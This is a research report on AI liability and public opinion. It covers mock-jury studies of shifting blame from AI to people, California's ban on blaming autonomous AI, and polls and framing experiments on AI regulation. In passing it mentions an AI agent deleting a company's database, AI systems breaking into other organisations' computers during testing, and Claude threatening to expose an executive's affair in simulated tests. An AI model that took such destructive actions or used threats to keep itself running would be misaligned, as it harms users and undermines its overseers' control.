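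Some of the crossings look deliberate. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the victim from losing all compensation, and otherwise gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story doesn't mention. Nobody who explained a crossing mentioned compensation.

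Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for cases where two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause one harm. The victim could then collect from the company even if the jury had moved the machine's fault to a user who can't pay. The reform wouldn't help when the fault moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The researchers accept that the change could slow small AI developers, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

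They also argue that jurors wouldn't abuse the reform by inventing fault in an innocent company. The experiment gives this some support, since learning about joint and several liability barely changed how often participants found the company at fault. But the participants faced no injured person, heard no lawyers argue about whom to blame, and didn't have to agree on a verdict. They also all had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a test on the legal definition of fault. A real jury might therefore behave quite differently.

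### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that created the law, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument. Air Canada had tried a similar argument, calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot promised a passenger a discount that wasn't available. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

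The ban does little about leakage. Business groups objected that it might exclude evidence of other people's fault, and the final law expressly allows such evidence. A company's lawyers therefore can't tell a California jury that the agent deleted the records by itself, but they can point out that the restaurant owner gave it the password and that the owner's neighbour ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave that neighbour an average of 41% of the fault.

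Real cases can also involve more defendants than the experiment did. Axios reports that responsibility may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the firm that customised the agent, and the user. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. Jurors in such cases therefore have more parties to whom they could assign the machine's share of the blame, and less evidence for choosing among them.

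### Public support for making companies pay

Most people in Britain and the US want AI companies to be liable for harm. YouGov asked the British public about reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing. It found that 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing, and 42% wanted independent audits.

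In the same poll, 56% said the company that built and deployed the AI bore the most responsibility, 14% chose its researchers or engineers, and 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had breached. Most people evidently hold the maker responsible even when the story is about machines escaping control. However, the published answers add up to 99% and don't include the AI itself, so anyone who blamed the machine had to pick somebody else, much like the mock jurors.

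American results depend on what kind of harm the question describes:

- Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% of 2,000 adults agreed that families should have the right to sue if an AI product contributed to harms such as suicide or addiction in their child.
- DOAR (2026), a company that advises trial lawyers, found that two thirds of 1,010 people eligible for jury service thought chatbot companies should bear responsibility when their systems play a role in a suicide.
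- In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for an advocacy group, 59% said that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. Another 20% wanted Congress to protect the companies, and 21% were unsure.

The 90% comes from a question about children that offered no opposing argument or neutral answer. The 59% is probably closer to people's views on ordinary cases, although that question was also slanted. Its option to protect companies mentioned an AI helping someone build a chemical weapon, which must have made that option less attractive.

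Legislators have also proposed protecting AI companies. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, subject to further conditions (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). In Miller's *It's just a bill* (Capitol Fax, 2026), Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project cites a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. "Exempting" overstates what the bill would do, because companies would still be liable for critical harms they caused recklessly or intentionally. The same article reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill but later told the state senate that it did not support the liability shield.

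None of these polls varied the account of who or what caused the harm, so they can't show whether either frame increases support. A few politicians cite the danger of the machines as a reason to hold companies liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a Senate hearing at which Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for making technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

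### Verdicts, laws and corporate greed

A juror decides who was at fault in one case under rules others wrote, while a voter who supports a liability law is choosing the rules for future cases. The same person could want AI companies to pay for all the harm their products do and still find, as a juror in a negligence case, that the company had been careful. Someone could also support a family's right to sue and then decide against the family at trial.

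DOAR also found that people who were more familiar with AI were less likely to hold companies responsible for suicides. If familiarity is the cause, juries could become more lenient toward AI companies as more people use chatbots, even while the public keeps supporting liability laws. But the finding may instead reflect that people who already like AI use it more.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the corporate-greed frame, because all the harms were unintentional and the researchers didn't vary the company's motives. A story about greed might stop jurors from blaming the machine at first, or persuade them to shift the machine's share of the blame to the company later. It might also add little, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that rushed to beat its competitors no more than one that had merely tested too little. Earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues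 cite also found that jurors already held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

Evidence of greed would matter least under strict liability and perhaps most under a shield like the one in the Illinois bill. Under that shield, carelessness wouldn't be enough to make a company liable, but proof that managers knew about a danger and launched anyway could decide the case.

The case of the deleted records would be a good test of this. Participants read that the company could easily have built a feature that made the agent ask before deleting files. Researchers could tell a random half of them that managers had removed that feature to launch sooner, then compare how much the two groups blamed the company. If they also asked everyone about a proposed liability law, they could see whether anger at one company carries over into support for rules that cover all companies.

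## Experiments on whether framing changes support for AI regulation

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about either a reckless AI company or an AI acting on its own, and then measured their support for regulation. Similar experiments have tested messages about corporate profit, descriptions of an autonomous AI, and articles that use either companies or machines as the grammatical subject. Each either omits one of the two frames or does not report results on policy support.

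Some research that looks like a direct test of framing doesn't vary the framing. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied what a regulation would do and who would write it, but not the reason for regulating. *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, recommends describing AI regulation as "reining in billionaire tech power", because this appeals to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. Its evidence is a question that made people choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" (about 64%) and supporting business and engineers to drive growth (27%). Everybody saw the same two options, so the answers can't show whether attacking billionaires increases support for regulating AI.

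### Messages about corporate profit

The best test so far of the corporate-greed frame comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how advocates should talk about social issues. It ran three online survey experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, and others went straight to the questions (FrameWorks Institute, *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

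Several messages accused companies of greed. One described "a system that puts corporate profits over public interests" and said corporations could build AI that increased their profits and ignore the harm it caused. Another accused companies of low standards and irresponsible programming, and said nobody held them accountable.

In one wave, the institute also asked people to rate ten policy proposals on a seven-point scale. The proposals included letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, making companies publish independent audits of their training data, and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. The list covers liability and general regulation well and lab oversight to some extent, but it doesn't cover compute controls.

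The institute's published results give no figures for policy support. The graphs show only whether messages changed people's understanding of AI. For example, messages about the people who choose the data, write the programs and check the results reduced agreement with the claim that AI doesn't need humans by 4% or 6%, depending on the version.

The institute published graphs to back up its recommendations, so it may have left out the results on policy support because the messages had no effect or because it had no use for those figures. One of its recommendations is to talk about AI as an issue of social power, with a handful of companies in control. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the evidence for this comes from short interviews, in which people who had read about powerful companies talked more about industry regulation. If the same theme had clearly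 increased support for regulation among thousands of survey respondents, the institute would probably have mentioned it, so the omission is weak evidence that the effect was small or absent.

The experiments could also have missed a real effect. The last wave divided 3,379 people among 14 messages and a group with no message, or about 225 people per group. With groups that small, researchers could reliably detect only an unusually large effect.

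Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to the greed framing, because the messages about profit also described harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and most called for companies to be held accountable.

In FrameWorks Institute's interviews and focus groups, people tended to see technology as a neutral tool, so when it did harm they blamed whoever was using it. The institute thinks this leads them to underestimate the need to regulate the industry. If so, campaigns about misuse may struggle to win support for AI regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, but many of them may only want the police to catch criminals who use it.

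Emphasising the people behind AI may also weaken the case for stopping its development. When participants who worried about AI taking over read that it has no humanlike awareness, many seemed reassured. The institute counts this as a success, because it wants people to think about bias and inequality instead of what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns". Advocates of a ban on superhuman AI would see it differently, since perceived risk was the best predictor of support for bans in the survey by Bullock and colleagues. Telling people that humans control AI might still help the case for audits and lawsuits. However, the evidence for the reassurance comes from 36 people in focus groups and two rounds of 50 interviews, and most of the work predates agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

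### Describing an AI as autonomous

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the autonomous-failure frame and did publish results on policy. They ran four experiments with 2,702 Americans recruited through Prolific. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

Participants read about Corion, an invented AI assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. In the other version, Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed another calculation. Everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

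The descriptions changed how people saw Corion. In the first experiment, participants rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 after reading the autonomous version and 12 after reading the other.

The researchers then measured two attitudes to AI in general, each with three statements on a seven-point scale:

- Perceived harm included the statement that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations.
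- Support for bans, which the researchers call "AI Caution", included a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and an item about banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel.

Three of the experiments varied Corion's autonomy. The table shows how much describing Corion as autonomous changed each attitude. The figures for the two larger experiments were calculated from the published test statistics.

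| Participants | Change in perceived harm | Change in support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| 254 | +0.28 SD | +0.12 SD (not significant) |
| 741 | +0.24 SD | 0.06 SD, direction not stated (not significant) |
| 1,451 | +0.11 SD | less than 0.01 SD (not significant) |

Autonomy made AI seem more threatening in every experiment, but never significantly increased support for bans. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that what people learn about one AI's abilities may have little effect on their policy preferences.

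The results leave open whether fear affects views about policy. In every experiment, people who saw more harm in AI were also more supportive of bans, with a correlation of 0.51 in the smallest experiment. If that correlation came entirely from fear causing support, a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm would increase support for bans by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The observed increase was close to that, at 0.12, but an experiment with 254 people was far too small to confirm that fear had an effect. Its margin of error ran from a fall of 0.24 points on the seven-point scale to a rise of 0.71.

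The experiment with 1,451 people is more informative. The same calculation predicts that support would rise by only 0.06 standard deviations, because the description raised perceived harm so little. The observed change was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. Calling an AI autonomous therefore probably changes support for these bans by a tenth of a standard deviation at most. A message that frightened people more might still increase support more.

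A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the result. In the experiment that varied only whether Corion could feel, describing it as sentient raised support for bans by 0.30 standard deviations, so the scores had room to rise.

Later experiments did not replicate that finding. In the next one, describing Corion as sentient lowered support for bans by about 0.15 standard deviations, and in the largest it made no difference. The researchers suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT between experiments, or the way they separated sentience from autonomy, might explain the reversal, but it could also be chance. If they had stopped after the sentience-only experiment, campaigners might now be citing it as proof that describing AI as sentient increases support for bans. Any framing result based on a few hundred people warrants suspicion.

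Corion is also a poor example of an autonomous failure, because it doesn't harm anyone. It reads about the weather, and its boss treats it unfairly. In the smallest experiment, the autonomous version increased agreement that AIs deserve respectful treatment by 0.44 standard deviations, and agreement that considerations of fairness apply to them by 0.33. That sympathy could have offset some of the effect of fear, since people who think AIs deserve fair treatment may not want to ban them. A story about an agent that deletes a company's records would probably produce less sympathy and more alarm.

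The bans also fit the story poorly. Someone unsettled by an assistant that switches itself on might want safety tests or a guaranteed off switch but have no opinion about AI-enhanced humans. The experiments didn't measure support for testing, liability or compute controls.

An earlier experiment on robots had a different result. Pauketat and colleagues report that describing a robot as autonomous increased both the sense of threat and support for halting robotics research. A robot's autonomy may be more worrying than a software assistant's because a robot can hit someone. Halting robotics research is also a more obvious response to a threatening robot than banning AI-enhanced humans is to Corion.

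### Articles that say who is acting

Critics of the word "rogue" usually object more broadly to writing as if AI systems think, decide and act by themselves. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this language changes what readers believe. Their 815 participants, all Americans without a background in computer science, answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about AI.

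Most participants read about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. The researchers edited each set of articles to produce a humanlike version and a plain one, changing verbs normally used for humans and sentences that treated the AI as the one acting. Recommendation systems, for instance, were "smart engines" that made predictions in the humanlike version and sets of algorithms that "companies use to make predictions" in the plain one.

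Participants then ranked the user, the AI's developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible they were for various harms. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, and a customer arrives to find the place closed. Participants also answered questions about losing control of AI, AI replacing workers, whether testing makes AI safer, and whether AI is good for society.

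The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times more likely if the wording makes no difference than if it does. Bayes factors are useful here because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined both kinds of article, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings and loss of control. The result was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI would teach as well as human teachers.

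The articles on recommendation systems are more relevant to the argument about blame, because their plain version named companies as the users of the technology. Naming companies didn't change how much responsibility people assigned to developers or AI systems. In the articles on language models, the plain version often removed the actor, for example by changing a sentence about how models "think and make the decisions they do" to one about "the mechanisms behind them". The results for these articles again favoured no effect on developers' responsibility, but were inconclusive for the AI's responsibility and for loss of control.

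This suggests that correcting journalists' verbs is unlikely to change public opinion. It fits with Lima and colleagues' finding that a sentence about machine learning did not change whom people blamed for an AI's decision. It also means that writers who use ordinary active sentences to describe what an agent did probably aren't helping the companies much.

The experiment is a much weaker test of the two frames. The researchers deliberately chose neutral articles that don't describe companies cutting corners or machines escaping human control. For example, "Companies use algorithms to make predictions" mentions companies without accusing them of anything. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated exposure over years could have effects that a single sitting could not. The experiment didn't measure support for any policy, so its results bear on regulation only if views about responsibility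 or control affect what laws people want.

### Alarming articles

Another 97 people in the same study read a packet of articles about the dangers of AI, which the researchers called "Doomsday". They used it to check whether reading could change people's views at all. The packet included an overview of catastrophic risks, such as an AI seeking power by hacking systems, and a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaving Google to warn about the technology. It also had an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Much of this material fits the autonomous-failure frame, although Hinton's warning about false information online is at least partly about misuse.

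These articles made readers less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37).

Reading about dangerous machines didn't seem to make people excuse the companies. The results favoured no change in the responsibility people assigned to developers (Bayes factor 3.3) or to users (Bayes factor 4.8). This evidence is modest, but it bears directly on the critics' worry because the machines in the articles behave very badly. More surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether the articles increased fear of losing control.

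The finding about AI's effect on society is more reliable than most of the others because the researchers asked the same question before and after the articles. For most topics, they used different questions each time, in a fixed order. If the later questions about testing happened to prompt more doubt, people would appear to lose confidence whatever they had read. Comparing these readers with those who read the neutral articles would have helped with this problem.

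If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it could complicate campaigns for lab oversight. People who stop believing that tests can make AI safe might want much tougher tests, or they might decide that testing is pointless and only a ban would work. Advocates who describe machines that deceive their makers should probably also explain how outside testers could detect the deception.

Hou and colleagues had some reason to expect alarming articles to change people's opinions. They cite an earlier American survey experiment in which people read articles about either the benefits or the risks of AI, and which article they read affected their support for developing the technology. Support for development is closer to a policy question, but people can become less enthusiastic about AI development without wanting a law against it. The experiment also compared benefits with risks, so it can't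 show whether it matters who causes the risk.

Another complaint about doomsday stories is that they distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that stories about existential risk did not reduce concern about present harms. Advocates who talk about runaway machines therefore don't seem to make people worry less about biased or badly made products. But anger at companies is different from concern about present harms, and these stories could affect it differently.

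### Warnings that changed demand for policy

Messages can increase demand for government action on AI, at least when they are about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician about automation and AI, while a control group read nothing. Both groups then said whether politicians should intervene.

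| Statement | What the politician predicted and promised | Change in demand for intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs and worse conditions, with policies to protect workers | +6.7 points |
| Balanced | An uncertain future, with policies to promote AI and protect workers | +4.0 points |
| Optimistic | Higher productivity and new jobs, with policies to promote AI | −2.6 points |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%. This increase of about 0.14 standard deviations is small but useful for three paragraphs of text. Some of it may be due to the politician's promise to protect workers rather than the warning.

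The extra demand for action was not mainly a demand to restrain companies. When people picked their preferred policy from a list of nine, those who had read any of the statements were slightly more likely to choose constraints on big technology firms, such as stronger regulation or breaking them up. The optimistic and pessimistic statements had about the same effect. Warning people that AI will take jobs may convince them that the government should act, without suggesting that it should restrain companies. A tax on robots was more popular, though, among people who read the warning than among those who read the optimistic statement.

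Battiston and colleagues also gave people a chance to act on their views by signing a petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points, even though the balanced statement increased demand for policy. Researchers who only ask whether people support a law could easily mistake a message like the balanced statement for a good campaign message.

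Warnings about jobs may work better when they are personal. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. They showed the AI following instructions and portrayed neither a greedy company nor a disobedient machine.

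Positive messages can also reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI. This result and the effect of the optimistic statement about jobs suggest that industry advertising could undo some of advocates' gains.

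*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registration by Bottan and Preuss (2026), describes a plan to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology helping them, or an unrelated economics lesson, and to measure their support for AI regulation. No results have been posted. Like the other experiments on jobs, this one doesn't vary who is to blame.

### Why an experiment might find nothing

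An experiment can fail to find a framing effect because the message doesn't persuade people, because nearly everyone already agrees with it (a ceiling effect), or because the sample is too small.

Ceiling effects are a serious problem for the most popular policies, such as the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans supported in the Quinnipiac poll. *UK Compass* found that 85% of Britons wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Even a perfect message could add only 14 or 15 points, and many of the remaining people probably have firm objections.

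Suppose a message persuades one in ten of the people who don't yet support a policy. If support starts at 50%, the message raises it to 55%. If support starts at 86%, the same message raises it to only 87.4%. An experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to detect the five-point rise reliably, but about 9,200 to detect the 1.4-point rise.

Researchers can get around this by asking about less popular policies, such as a ban on more powerful AI, which only 21% of voters chose over mandatory guardrails in the AI Policy Institute's poll. They can also measure how strongly people support a policy, or whether support survives a good argument against it. A yes-or-no question about whether AI needs safety rules is probably the worst choice for a framing experiment.

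The sample size that an experiment needs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

Here, d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.960 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations:

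n = 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01 = 1,570

Because the effect is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people, or 6,280 in each group.

Solving the formula for effect size gives the smallest effect that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. The group sizes for FrameWorks Institute and Battiston and colleagues are estimates that assume an even split of participants among the messages. The figure for Hou and colleagues is approximate because they used Bayes factors.

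| Experiment | People in each group | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, smallest autonomy experiment | about 127 | 0.35 SD |
| FrameWorks Institute, one message in the last wave | about 225 | 0.26 SD |
| Hou and colleagues, humanlike or plain wording | about 359 | 0.21 SD |
| Pauketat and colleagues, largest autonomy experiment | about 725 | 0.15 SD |
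| Battiston and colleagues, one statement | 2,700 to 3,300 | 0.07 SD |

Only the experiment on jobs was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.1. Most of the others would probably not have detected an effect of 0.14, the size of the pessimistic statement's effect. Their null results are therefore good evidence against large framing effects but do little to rule out small ones, which could still matter in a close vote.

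A difference between the two frames would be harder to detect than the effect of either one compared with no message. If a story about greed raised support by 0.10 standard deviations and a story about a disobedient machine raised it by 0.15, the difference would be only 0.05. Detecting that would take 6,280 people for each story, or about 25,000 for an experiment that also included the mixed account and a group with no story. With 1,570 people in each of those four groups, researchers could still detect a difference of 0.1 or more between the frames. That would take about 6,300 people in total, and Battiston and colleagues surveyed almost twice that many.

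## Message tests run by campaigns and pollsters

Campaigns and their pollsters have tested many more messages about greedy companies than academics have. They usually want to know which message to use and care less about whether any of them changes opinions, so their tests tend to show which message people find most persuasive or which one wins votes for a party. A message can succeed on either measure without increasing support for an AI law.

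### Populist videos and support for Democrats

The biggest set of tests is in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide presentation from March 2026. Blue Rose, which tests messages for Democrats, combined the results of survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts. It estimated how much each video increased support for Democrats, and found that videos with populist messages about AI increased support more than videos on other topics.

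In the one script Blue Rose publishes, a narrator warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that "mega-corporations" want to fire everyone and keep the profits. The narrator then promises anyone who loses a job to AI a guaranteed new one, income protection up to $250,000, healthcare, and protection from losing their home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

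The villains in the script are greedy and fire people, but nobody skips a safety test or releases a dangerous system. A viewer could therefore find the script completely convincing and still have no opinion about whether outsiders should test OpenAI's models.

More importantly, Blue Rose measured support for a party, not for any AI policy. Someone might move towards the Democrats after watching this video because they want free healthcare. A Republican might even become less keen on AI regulation after seeing Democrats campaign for it. Blue Rose plots each video's effect as a dot on a chart but doesn't state in its commentary how large the advantage over other topics was.

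The presentation also includes polls on policy, though these don't test messages. In a December 2025 survey of 6,265 people, 64% said America is rigged for the elite and 26% said it is mostly fair. That question didn't mention AI. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people, 55% said technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. Another 24% said companies should profit as much as the free market allows, and 21% were unsure.

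Voters were much less divided by party on whether AI companies should pay for lost jobs than on whether the country is rigged. Kamala Harris voters were 47 points more likely than Trump voters to call America rigged (88% to 41%), but only 18 points more likely to want the companies to pay (64% to 46%). Only 30% of Trump voters sided with the companies. Evidently, many people who don't believe that the elite has rigged the country still want AI companies to pay, so advocates may not need the whole populist argument to win support for this policy.

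### What the critics of the poll get right

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes populist attacks on the technology industry, considers the presentation Democratic campaigning. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* makes several complaints of varying quality.

ITIF's complaint about leading choices is mostly fair. Blue Rose asked whether government should give priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI or to helping American technology companies innovate, and 58% chose the workers and 20% the companies. The question gave a drawback for each option, but the drawbacks were unequal. Helping workers might limit companies' profits, which few people would mind, while helping companies might let them make money while eliminating American jobs. ITIF adds that the question presents workers and companies as being in conflict, although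 new technology has often raised living standards. The 55% figure is also hard to interpret, because that option combined a limit on profits with a duty to pay for lost jobs, and people could have chosen it for either reason.

ITIF is also right about the job-loss figure. Blue Rose gives no source for the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs in five years, and ITIF says mainstream economic estimates are nowhere near it. The claim is dishonest, and it also makes the experiment harder to interpret. If the video worked, the reason could be anger at corporations or fear of the 75% figure, and an honest campaign could use only the anger. But ITIF goes too far in saying that Blue Rose measured how well this false claim moves voters. Blue Rose tested whole videos, not single claims, and this script is one of over 1,000.

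The accusation that Blue Rose primed people with loaded language is weaker. ITIF objects to the phrase about using technology to "further stack the deck", but that phrase comes from Blue Rose's commentary for readers of its slides and doesn't appear in the published questions. The order of the questions could still have primed people, but Blue Rose doesn't publish it.

ITIF also says that Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, and led with the 69% who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures are on the same slide, along with a third question about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 39% were pessimistic and 18% optimistic. The near-even split that ITIF prefers depends on the question's wording at least as much as the 69% figure does.

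A better objection is that Blue Rose mixes up worry about prices with worry about AI. It says voters experience the two as one threat, but it has published no question about whether people connect them. In its ranking of issues by importance, AI came 29th out of 39, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

Blue Rose states that it measured support for Democrats, which is a good reason not to treat its result as evidence about AI policy. Partisanship is a poor reason to think the result is false, since a party that pays to broadcast adverts wants to know which ones work. However, the party has less reason to publish tests in which populism failed.

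### Jobs, children and extinction

Another test found that a message about inequality was one of the weaker messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

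Over two days in October 2025, each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions, picking the best and worst of four messages drawn from a set of 18. An average participant therefore saw every message about three times. The messages covered six themes, with three messages for each:

- **Jobs** did best overall.
- **Children** also did well, and its three messages had the most consistent scores.
- **Weapons of mass destruction** had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest people.
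- **Mental health** did poorly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. Without it, the theme would have been about average.
- **Inequality** did poorly too, though people aged 25 to 34 were more receptive.
- **Existential risk** did worst.

The weapons theme is closest to the malicious misuse frame, inequality to corporate greed, and existential risk to autonomous failure. If the themes are matched this way, misuse did better than greed, which did better than autonomous failure. But the themes differ in the harm they describe as well as in who is to blame, and none of them matches a frame well. A person can worry that AI will make the rich richer without thinking that any company has behaved recklessly. The most successful theme was jobs, which people can worry about without blaming anyone.

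The paper's summary slightly overstates how poorly the extinction theme performed. It says extinction was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has shown these mechanisms apply to AI in particular. Their evidence that job messages lead to action is also uncertain. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so someone who picks a jobs message as the best reason to contact Congress may well work on their own job prospects instead.

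Like any MaxDiff ranking, this one doesn't show whether any message increases support for a policy. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages raised support for safety testing by four to six points or none raised it by even half a point. The test had no control group, and respondents didn't answer questions about any specific policy.

### How greed can win one test and lose another

Populism did well in Blue Rose's testing, while inequality had a disappointing result in Trippenbach and colleagues' MaxDiff test. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the populist script also includes jobs, the winning theme in the MaxDiff test. The script opens with people losing their jobs and then blames corporations. In the MaxDiff test, people who cared about both jobs and inequality had to choose between them, and most chose jobs. A message that combined the two might have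 beaten either one.

The studies also made different comparisons. Blue Rose compared populist AI videos with videos on other political topics, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared AI messages only with each other. Populist messages about AI could therefore work better for Democrats than messages on most other topics, but less well than a plain warning about AI and jobs.

The populist script also promised that people who lose their jobs will get new ones and keep their houses. That is attractive to a viewer who expects to lose her job, even if she has no strong feelings about billionaires. The MaxDiff messages were short statements with little room for a plan.

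Finally, a message can change people's votes even if they would not choose it. People are not very good at predicting what will persuade them. Someone might rate an attack on corporations as crude but still think worse of the other party after hearing it. If that happens often, an experiment like Blue Rose's is the better method, though it would be more useful to AI advocates if it measured support for AI policy.

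### Blaming billionaires

The best-known British evidence for attacking the rich is the *UK Compass* survey, in which 64% preferred reining in billionaires to supporting business. Support for reining in billionaires was unusually broad, reaching 90% among people planning to vote for the left-wing Greens and 55% among supporters of the right-wing Reform UK. Conservatives split almost evenly, with 47% in favour and 49% against.

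Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, an edition of the same report with fuller charts, shows that the question had two versions. Billionaires and wealthy corporations were using AI to get richer at the expense of people's jobs and wages in one version, and to control people's lives and the country in the other. The alternative in both was to encourage the businesses and scientists behind the technology. The table shows how many people in each of the report's six attitude groups chose to rein in the billionaires.

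| Group | Typical attitude | Getting richer | Taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | Very worried, almost no trust in government | 91% | 85% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | Use AI a lot but worry about it | 77% | 81% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | Mostly older, few have tried AI | 68% | 66% |
| Uncertain Middle | No settled view | 55% | 55% |
| Hopeful Regulators | Like AI and want strong rules | 44% | 41% |
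| Market Optimists | See AI as a useful tool | 31% | 42% |

In Diffusion's figures, Alarmed Populists preferred the version about wealth by six points, although its commentary says the version about control did slightly better among the most populist groups. Only Market Optimists showed a larger gap, and they disliked the attack on wealth more than the attack on power. Overall, it seems to matter little whether people hear that billionaires want money or control. Neither version described a machine acting on its own, so the test compares two kinds of human misconduct.

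*UK Compass* counts the Hopeful Regulators among the three groups that make up the majority for AI guardrails, but more of them chose to support business in both versions (52% to 44% in the version about wealth). They want rules for AI but don't much like attacks on the people who build it. A campaign against billionaires might win Reform voters but lose some of the people who already want AI rules.

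One part of the British survey randomly assigned respondents to three versions of a question about how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. The first version ended there, the second added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third added "before China does". The share answering "extremely" or "very" important was 53%, 63% and 55%, respectively.

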